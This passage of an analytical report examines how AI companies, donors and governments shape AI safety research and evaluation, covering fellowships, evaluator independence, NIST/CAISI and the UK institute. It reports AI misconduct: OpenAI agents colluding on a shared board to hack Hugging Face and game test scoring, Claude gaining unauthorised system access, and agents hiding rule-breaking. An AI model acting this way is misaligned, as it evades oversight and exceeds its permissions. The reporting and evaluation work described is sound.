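Access programmes can also enable research that commercial products would not support. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says that the company has given selected safety researchers special access since 2022, before it began selling Claude. Without such access, outsiders would be even less able to check a company's claims. But *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that a company that selects researchers by topic can miss useful work it did not expect.

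### How academics adapt their agendas

*A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024), presented to the Association of Internet Researchers, includes the largest set of interviews on this subject. Between May 2022 and March 2023, the researchers interviewed 90 academics, with equal numbers from the United States, Britain and Australia. All the interviewees belonged to university research networks with "AI" in their branding, and their fields ranged from computer science to the humanities. The study was about AI research in general, not safety.

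Some of the academics had changed their research to suit industry. Others kept the same work but described it in terms more appealing to companies. One humanities scholar said that following their own interests would have made them a more traditional academic, but they had chosen to "shape a research agenda that could get funded".

Berman and colleagues call industry's influence "not straightforward" because much of it passes through public institutions. Governments and universities reward research with a visible impact, which often means applied work with partners outside the university. An academic may therefore seek a company partner to win a public grant or a promotion, even if no company has offered money. Insecure contracts add to the pressure, because many researchers expect to move between universities and industry.

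Many of the academics did not see themselves as victims of this influence. Several were more worried that companies would lose interest in their work. Others had adopted industry's goals and wanted to create methods that many people could use in many places. Berman and colleagues compare this to technology companies building one product for many markets.

Industry's interest also created some work that critics of AI companies might welcome. One interviewee said that public funders were withdrawing from the humanities but saw value in AI ethics, partly because large companies said they needed ethicists. Humanities scholars then began to present themselves as AI ethics researchers. Companies may have helped draw these scholars towards studying the social effects of AI, though perhaps towards the kind of ethics work that companies would hire someone to do.

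The study shows how academics adapt, but not how many do so or which topics they abandon. People who join an AI network may also be unusually willing to work with companies. Replacing company grants for safety research with public money would not necessarily remove companies' influence, because public funders may reward the same partnerships.

### Fellowships and jobs

Fellowships combine a salary, computing power and a possible route to a job. Anthropic started its Fellows Program in late 2024. The program matches each fellow with a mentor from the company and a safety project, which has to fit Anthropic's research priorities. Fellows work on the project for several months and are expected to produce something public, usually a paper. They mostly use open models and public APIs, so the company provides supervision and money more than access to anything confidential.

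Anthropic has said that more than 80% of the programme's first group produced papers and more than 40% later joined the company full-time. The programme is therefore partly a way to recruit researchers. Most new AI PhDs from North American universities already go into industry. The rest of the group could take their training elsewhere, including to universities and charities.

OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in 2026. It offers a stipend, mentors from the company and computing support, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Its priority topics include evaluation, ethics, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. The first group is due to finish in February 2027, so there is no record yet of where fellows go afterwards.

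An independent programme can also serve companies' needs. *Model access for third-parties* classifies most projects at MATS, a fellowship programme, as developing techniques for the labs to adopt. This is one person's classification, and such work may be a good result, since a safety technique protects few people until a company uses it.

The strongest argument for these schemes is that safety research needs experienced supervisors, many of whom work at AI companies. Fellows have also studied how training can go wrong, in addition to testing finished products. Anthropic fellows helped show that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. This gave every company that trains models on other models' output a reason to worry.

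Company fellowships may also affect the research of applicants who are rejected. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places, and half of them spend three months on a project meant to impress the company's mentors. Those 500 people would do 125 years of work on topics the company likes, most of it unpaid by the company. If each of the 30 fellows then worked for six months, the fellowship would produce only 15 years of work. The applicants might have chosen the same topics anyway, and the practice might make them better researchers. Separating these effects would require comparing the topics applicants worked on before and after the company announced its priorities.

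## Donors and evaluators with ties to AI companies

Some people who fund independent AI safety research have made money from the companies it examines, or expect to. Their grants count as philanthropy, so the small share of company money in grant lists understates how much of the field's funding depends on AI companies doing well.

### Investors who fund safety research

In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, worth $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who later contributed to the AI Safety Fund, led the round. The other investors included Eric Schmidt and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes Tallinn as an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

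All three men also fund safety research. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

These ties can make a group's funding look more varied than it is. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, raised more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and argues that diverse funding helps the group stay independent. Three are Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors all invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. The fourth is the AI companies' own AI Safety Fund. The fifth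 is the Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy founded with its $55 million commitment.

Having five funders protects FAR.AI if one of them loses interest, but offers less protection if AI companies fall in value, which could reduce several of the funders' budgets at once. But the money is also paying for a new team that will look for ways to verify developers' safety claims, which an investor trying to shield a company from scrutiny would be unlikely to fund.

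The donors were interested in catastrophic risk before they held Anthropic shares, so the shares can't explain how that interest began. Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, four years before Anthropic's first large funding round. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for six months. The shares could still affect how the donors' views develop. For example, a donor who came to favour much heavier legal liability for AI companies would lose money by funding research that made the case for it.

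One answer to this worry, which Bak-Coleman expected, is that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. These donors can no longer get richer from the shares, but the charity's budget still depends on the share price. Suppose a charity holds $1 billion of an AI company's shares and pays an evaluator $10 million a year. If the evaluator publishes a damaging report and the share price falls by 2%, the charity loses $20 million, twice the evaluator's annual funding. The people who run the charity may gladly accept that loss, because they support evaluators to find problems. But they have a financial reason to prefer that no one finds any, even if none of them would personally gain.

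### Donations still to come

Anthropic's founders could soon be among the largest donors in the field. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge doesn't commit them to any particular cause, so it is unclear how much would go to AI safety.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reports that Berger described this as four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. The figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. It covers giving to all causes, but if donors gave 1% of it to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, more than half the total value of grants since 2005 recorded in the dataset compiled in 2026.

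Money on that scale could pay for work that companies neglect, including theory and research on everyday harms. It could also worsen industrial selection, because the donors would have worked at AI companies and would probably know and admire researchers who think as they do. This could happen even if the donors had no intention of protecting their former employer.

Donors, evaluators and AI companies can already have close ties. Redwood Research, for example, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and in 2026 OpenAI brought it in to help investigate OpenAI's own agents. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, a connection that few people have considered.

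### The AI Evaluator Forum

The argument over these ties became more pressing in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains the appeal: most outside evaluators have tested models before release through the same kind of interface that customers use, but some risks depend on how a company runs its models internally.

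The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of 12 research organisations. Its members include Transluce, Guidelight and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about risk. On 18 September it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. They asked AI companies to:

- use evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with AI companies and whose pay does not depend on their findings
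- admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public
- allow evaluators to publish their findings, with redactions only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unwelcome result
- give evaluators the access that senior staff doing similar work have.

The first condition also requires evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but it doesn't mention donors who own shares in the company.

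Bak-Coleman argued two months later that many of the Forum's members fall short of the independence called for in the letter. Billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman accepts that there are exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and does not accuse any individual of bad faith, but argues that the public would not trust such an arrangement in another industry. If BP and Shell investors had funded a charity that set up groups to inspect oil companies, few people would call those inspectors independent.

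The comparison works better for trust than for donors' motives. Someone who invests in an oil company and funds its inspectors presumably wants the company to look clean. Tallinn and others invested in AI while publicly warning that it could kill everyone, so it is less clear what they want evaluators to find. Bak-Coleman also maps relationships but does not identify any evaluation result that a donor changed or any topic that an evaluator dropped because of a donor.

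METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets a similar test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. A conflict that comes from one employee's job history or investments is usually manageable. But if the conflict comes from the donors who support much of the field, METR can't remove it by taking one person off a project.

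People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, acknowledged its length, about 19 pages, and then listed what it leaves out:

| Tie | What AEF-1 covers | What Bak-Coleman thinks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Staff who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |
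| Competitors | Disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator | A ban on control by a competitor |
| Family | Shares held directly by a spouse or dependant | Other relatives, friends and colleagues |
| Future access | No effective safeguard | Fear that a harsh report will mean no further invitations |
| Donors | No duty to disclose their shares in AI companies | Donors who gain when the company does well |

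Some of the gaps have already mattered. One person who worked on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Another evaluator had left OpenAI before helping METR assess it, and the checklist did not record that either. Many scientific journals ask about earlier ties; *PNAS*, for instance, asks about the previous four years.

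The competitor gap may matter more as companies admit more evaluators. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. A rival's investment might make an evaluator stricter with OpenAI, but an evaluator with a financial motive is not independent.

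AEF-1 has fewer gaps than it appears to from the list, because it also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to an evaluation. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question on the checklist would catch these cases. The information about the job talks with Anthropic came from METR's own published disclosures, even though the checklist has no specific question about them.

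People outside this network of donors and evaluators also signed the Forum's letter, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Joy Buolamwini, who is best known for exposing bias in facial recognition. Their support doesn't make the members independent, but it suggests that the conditions appeal to people with quite different views of AI's dangers.

### The Hugging Face investigations

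In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood investigate. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the three spent six days on site.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is much more alarming than an account a company would choose for its own publicity. It describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but had been writing on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

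OpenAI had published its own technical report shortly before METR and Redwood's postmortem. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a commentary on both, Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and had reflected little on its decisions or safety culture, while METR and Redwood had revealed far more. Having donors with shares in AI companies evidently did not prevent METR and Redwood from publishing findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

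But OpenAI is the wrong company for testing the most obvious donor conflict, because Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers. A report that damages OpenAI might not hurt an Anthropic investor, and could even help. It could also hurt the whole industry if it led to stricter laws, so the investor's interest isn't clear.

The same incident, the Hugging Face break-in, brought a UN body into the dispute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members advise governments on the evidence about AI, released its first thematic brief, about the break-in, on 21 September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concludes that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break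 safety instructions and hide what they have done.

Four days later, *Byline Times* published Nafeez Ahmed's investigation of the panel, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026). Ahmed reports that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies the panel assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The acknowledgement supports the charge that ties existed, but it doesn't show that they softened the panel's conclusions, which were severe and concerned how companies train their most valuable products.

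According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the AI panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts and did not explain how it would manage their influence. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that sets their conflict-of-interest rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and left open how it would set its rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

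The panel also includes employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Google competes with OpenAI, while Microsoft owns a large stake in it, so the two companies have different interests in a brief about an OpenAI failure. Employment is a closer tie than a shared donor, and much easier for readers to see.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

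METR's work on Anthropic is a better test than its work on OpenAI because several safety donors invested in Anthropic. Anthropic argues in published reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and it invites METR to review parts of those reports.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with METR and both sides revised their documents. A review that METR published in May 2026 was blunter. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were crude, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also had not considered that AI might greatly speed up research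 before automating it fully.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons not in Anthropic's report. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research by itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised people to read the original.

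The sharpest criticism came in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

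Anthropic could have blocked that review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its comments, keeping all their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for its restraint, but a veto matters even if it is seldom used, because evaluators know about it while writing. The terms were better in November, when Anthropic could remove only non-public information and METR could tell readers if it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

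Outside scrutiny also improved Anthropic's own investigation of its models. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering material to share with METR discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Its own staff discovered the gap, but they might have missed the fourth case if they had not been preparing material for METR.

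### Who chooses the question

METR's reviews are good evidence that its ties haven't made it a mouthpiece for Anthropic, but they offer little evidence about the research agenda, because METR was assessing risks that Anthropic had selected. The August report covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out other harms, including false information and mass job losses.

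Suppose evaluators that protect a company criticise it in 30% of their reviews, and other evaluators do so in 60%. Someone who thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be either kind should raise the chance that it is not protecting the company from 50% to 67% after one critical review. But if both kinds review whatever the company gives them, their topics will be the same, so reading more reviews will not show which kind would have raised an unwelcome subject.

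Embedded evaluators could gain more control over what they study, since they would see internal records that might suggest new questions. In its letter, the Forum asks for evaluations of "significant incidents of real-world harm" as well as of models. GovAI recommends starting with a narrower scope that covers how companies monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also focuses on the danger that scheming models will escape control, though Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little without enough access, resources and influence over decisions.

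Neither proposal prioritizes effects on a product's users. Outside researchers wrote both, so companies did not need to impose that choice, which fits the explanation that evaluators and their donors already cared most about catastrophic risk. Companies can still benefit by inviting groups whose interests match the questions the companies are willing to answer, which would be industrial selection without a grant. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the four evaluators OpenAI chose but objected that their agreements fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

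Transluce is an important exception to critics' expectation that groups funded by AI company employees will avoid studying everyday harms. It receives money from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, but it has evaluated how chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. Bak-Coleman objects that one of the evaluation's co-authors had previously consulted for OpenAI, which readers should know when they judge the findings.

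## Companies in government AI safety consortia and institutes

Governments can study questions that companies have no reason to fund. But public bodies ask companies for technical advice and need their permission to test unreleased models, so companies might influence public research as well. Dated documents from the United States, Britain and the European Union help show whether priorities changed after companies became involved or after politicians gave new orders.

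### Who joined the NIST consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the American agency for measurement and technical standards. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI directing NIST to write guidance on generative AI. Three days later NIST published a notice in the Federal Register (2023) inviting organisations to join an AI Safety Institute Consortium. Applicants had to send a letter of interest and, in most cases, sign a cooperative research and development agreement. Under this agreement a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with a partner but can't pay it. Members therefore cover their own costs, which is easier for a bank than for a small charity.

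NIST announced the consortium's first members in February 2024. The consortium had more than 290 members by that December, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. NIST's list, updated in October 2026, has 187 different organisations. Roughly 100 are companies, 41 are universities or parts of universities, and about 20 are campaign groups, think tanks or safety non-profits. The others include trade associations, research institutes and the New York Public Library. NIST changed the agreement in 2026 and existing members had to sign the new version, so the lower total doesn't necessarily mean that members left in protest.

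Only about seven of the companies are leading developers of AI models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Many others, such as Boeing, Mastercard, a seed company and the tractor maker Deere, mainly buy or use AI. The company members don't form a single bloc. A bank that might lose money because of a faulty model, for example, could want stricter tests than the firm selling it. The developers have some extra representation because their association, the Frontier Model Forum, is also a member.

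In 2026 NIST promised to admit organisations with relevant technical abilities to the consortium on a first-come, first-served basis, and it did not try to balance the membership. Members include the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI, as well as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. But a group that knows a lot about teenagers or tenants and little about software would have a weaker claim to join.

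### The working groups and what came out of them

NIST used a workshop on 17 November 2023 to create five working groups, according to Husch Blackwell's *NIST introduces the leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The table matches the groups by subject with drafts that NIST (2024) listed for April 2024 and with work that consortium members presented that December.

| Working group | Related work in 2024 |
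|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Draft guide to generative AI's risks (April); template for sharing risk information (December) |
| Synthetic content | Draft report on AI-generated content (April) |
| Capability evaluations | Findings on how to test for chemical and biological misuse (December) |
| Red-teaming | No separate item |
| Safety and security | Draft guide to secure software development (April); assessment of safeguards against misuse (December) |

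The consortium can't have chosen the topics of NIST's April 2024 drafts, although the topics of its groups match NIST's outputs well. The White House had ordered most of that work in October 2023, and NIST had created the groups before it announced any members. NIST had also collected public comments between December and February. Members had less than three months to influence the drafts as a consortium, though many could have sent comments earlier.

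Companies may have had more influence before Biden's executive order. In July 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would red-team their models and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Both subjects appeared in the order and then in the working groups. But the White House had negotiated those promises with the companies, so either side could have proposed the subjects.

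NIST's final guide to generative AI's risks, published in July 2024, also counts against the simplest version of the capture argument. NIST listed 12 risks, including harmful bias, environmental damage and copyright infringement, and warned that people might rely too much on AI systems or become emotionally entangled with them. Leading companies had published little on several of these subjects, but their membership did not keep those subjects out of the guide. NIST said much less about what companies should be legally required to do, but it has always written voluntary guidance and has little power to make rules.

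### A new government rewrites the agreement

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. In early March, NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus* reports that the previous version had encouraged work on finding and fixing discriminatory behaviour in models. NIST also dropped mention of tools for tracing where content came from and labelling AI-generated material, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, which carried the same story. One of the consortium's five working groups had been set up to study synthetic content.

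Written instructions to researchers to stop emphasising particular subjects are rare, and this one came from a government agency. The administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks.

The consortium then dropped out of sight. When NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* called this the first news of it in some time. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published at the end of July, said that activities should resume "in earnest" in August. There are now six task groups:

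- writing first drafts of standards for testing AI systems
- labelling data for NIST's programme on AI's risks and effects
- identifying gaps in evaluation methods
- reducing bias, misinformation, leaks and faulty reasoning in language models used by intelligence analysts
- designing standard documents to describe models and data
- measuring chemical and biological risks.

NIST cited a 2020 law, one of Trump's executive orders and the Action Plan when it announced the new groups. It told applicants that it had chosen some areas of work to suit "current domestic priorities". Most of the groups develop tests or measurements. Because measurement is NIST's job, it would probably have emphasised this work even without any AI companies among the members, although the emphasis is also what critics of company influence would expect.

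The fourth group, which works with the government's intelligence research agency, still covers misinformation and bias. Apparently, a subject the administration wanted removed from general guidance was still acceptable when intelligence agencies needed a reliable tool. The second group might also examine everyday effects, because the programme it supports includes trials with ordinary users. No group focuses on regulating AI companies.

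### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The consortium helped with guidance, while the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within NIST, tested models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's first agreements with companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 although no law required them to. The companies would let the institute examine their major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. They would also work together on ways to measure and reduce risks.

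The institute was already moving towards national security. In November 2024, while Biden was still president, it created a taskforce of government agencies to test AI for threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. NIST reports that more than ten agencies had joined by May 2026.

The Trump administration changed the institute's name and instructions. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration planned to dismiss some of the institute's staff as part of wider cuts. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,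 and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with those of rival countries, look for hidden dangers in the rivals' models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* found little dramatic change in the center's work and attributed the new name to Republicans' dislike of the word "safety". Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* described the change as part of a broader pattern of technology firms benefiting from the new administration. Both have a point. The center continued to test for dangerous abilities, but defending companies against foreign regulators is an odd role for a body that tests their products.

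In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often gave it versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see capabilities that the usual safeguards would hide.

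This kind of access suits research on hacking and weapons. NIST's announcement does not mention usage logs, which research on everyday harms would need.

### Evaluations that stay private

In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected within weeks, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but still had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

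Despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, still wanted more, and his letter to the commerce secretary cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The Action Plan had specifically required CAISI to study both topics.

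By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

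If CAISI shows its results only to officials and the company concerned, outside researchers lose research leads, just as they do when a company withholds an internal study.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute also relied on companies' goodwill at first. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The government founded the AI Safety Institute that November, alongside an international summit at Bletchley Park. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test their newest models before release. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

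The institute has also recruited senior people from the companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Such researchers know how developers train and test models, which a new public body could hardly learn from published papers alone.

Researchers hired from companies also bring their preferred research questions. In 2018, while at OpenAI, Irving and two colleagues proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. They used complexity theory to argue that a weak judge might supervise much stronger debaters. The institute later published work on debate, and the Alignment Project, its pooled fund, invites research on closely related problems. A government can adopt part of a company's research agenda by hiring the people who developed it,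 without the company having to press for it, just as companies adopted some of their agendas from charities and web forums.

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation. The government wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic that day, mainly about using AI in public services. The timing of the change fits better with a wish to stay close to Washington, or with ministers' own interest in security, than with Anthropic's influence. Britain, like the United States, had also declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

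Much of the research continued after the institute changed its name. In early 2024 it was already working on misuse, autonomous systems, safeguards and effects on society. The agenda it published in May 2025 still included how AI influences people and how society could withstand its effects, alongside hacking, dangerous science, crime and autonomous systems. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published what was effectively research on misinformation, a set of experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

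The institute also surveyed about 2,000 British adults that year and found that a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. Leading companies and technical conferences have mostly neglected everyday questions like this. Other public bodies could run such surveys without a company's help, but they may lack the money. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

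### Company pressure, access and political choice

In the United States, the evidence that the changes of 2025 were a political choice is much stronger than the evidence that companies influenced them through the NIST consortium. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the other leading developers belonged to the consortium both when it encouraged work on fairness and after it stopped, so their membership does not explain the changes. A new administration took office in between, and its speeches and orders came before the new agreements.

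The companies could still have influenced the politicians instead. Some of the new instructions suited the companies, especially the one about foreign regulation. Showing that companies were behind those instructions would require evidence from their dealings with the White House and Congress, which a list of consortium members doesn't provide.

The administration has also treated some company ties as a disadvantage. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that in April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI and replaced him within days. Khanna wrote that many people attributed the replacement to the government's hostility to Anthropic. The government may still be influenced by other companies, but it is hardly following orders from the industry as a whole.

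Companies do not always want weaker public testing. OpenAI urged American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may have wanted trustworthy tests or hoped that a friendly federal tester would spare it from stricter state laws, and either motive would explain the request.

Voluntary access probably has a steadier but narrower effect. An institute that wants to examine a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer and propose tests the developer will accept. This could favour national security testing, where companies and governments share an interest in finding dangerous abilities early. But CAISI renegotiated its agreements after its orders changed, so companies accepted at least some priorities officials had already set. Researchers would need to know which tests the companies refused to see what work the reliance on voluntary access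 ruled out.

### Writing standards for the EU's AI Act

European and American companies have a more formal role in the European Union's AI Act. The act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and technical standards fill in the details. If the European Commission accepts a standard and a company follows it, regulators presume the company has met the matching legal requirement, so the people who write the standard help decide how much testing is enough.

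Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, manage this work through a joint committee, JTC 21. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members, or about 79, worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. Civil society groups had far fewer members.

The standards bodies answer that the necessary expertise lies in industry, which is largely true of the engineering. People who have built a risk-management system or tested a medical device know which requirements are workable, and a standard written without them might fail in practice. The defence is weaker for decisions about how much discrimination is tolerable or when a person must be able to overrule a machine. Trade unions, patients and lawyers also have relevant expertise, but few of their organisations can spare an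 employee for years of unpaid meetings.

The Commission set the committee's main subjects in May 2023, when it asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Company members could not easily drop one of these, so their influence is more likely to appear in the details of the standards. For example, they might prefer a standard that requires a company to document its checks for bias over one that sets a maximum error rate. If the committee adopted it, researchers would have more reason to study documentation than to work out what the maximum should be. Tobacco companies influenced the standards for measuring tar in a similar way.

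A majority of the members does not by itself give companies control of the result, because national standards bodies nominate the experts and vote on drafts, and the Commission can refuse to recognise a standard that falls short of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted consultants with companies, although some consultants may have no AI developers as clients. Its count shows that business interests were well represented and that the people the act is meant to protect were not.

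### Records that would show influence

A membership list doesn't distinguish someone who only observed from someone who wrote half a draft. It also leaves out people who influence a body from outside, through private meetings or by giving it access to a model. Successive drafts and records of comments would be much more informative about who influenced the work.

Suppose a committee drops a test for emotional dependence on chatbots from the final version of a standard. Company pressure is a good explanation if the committee's records show that three developers asked for the removal and most other members objected. It is much less likely if the records show that the test gave different results each time and that university members also wanted it removed. A researcher could also compare how often the committee accepted companies' requests with how often it accepted everyone else's, provided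 the requests were of similar difficulty.

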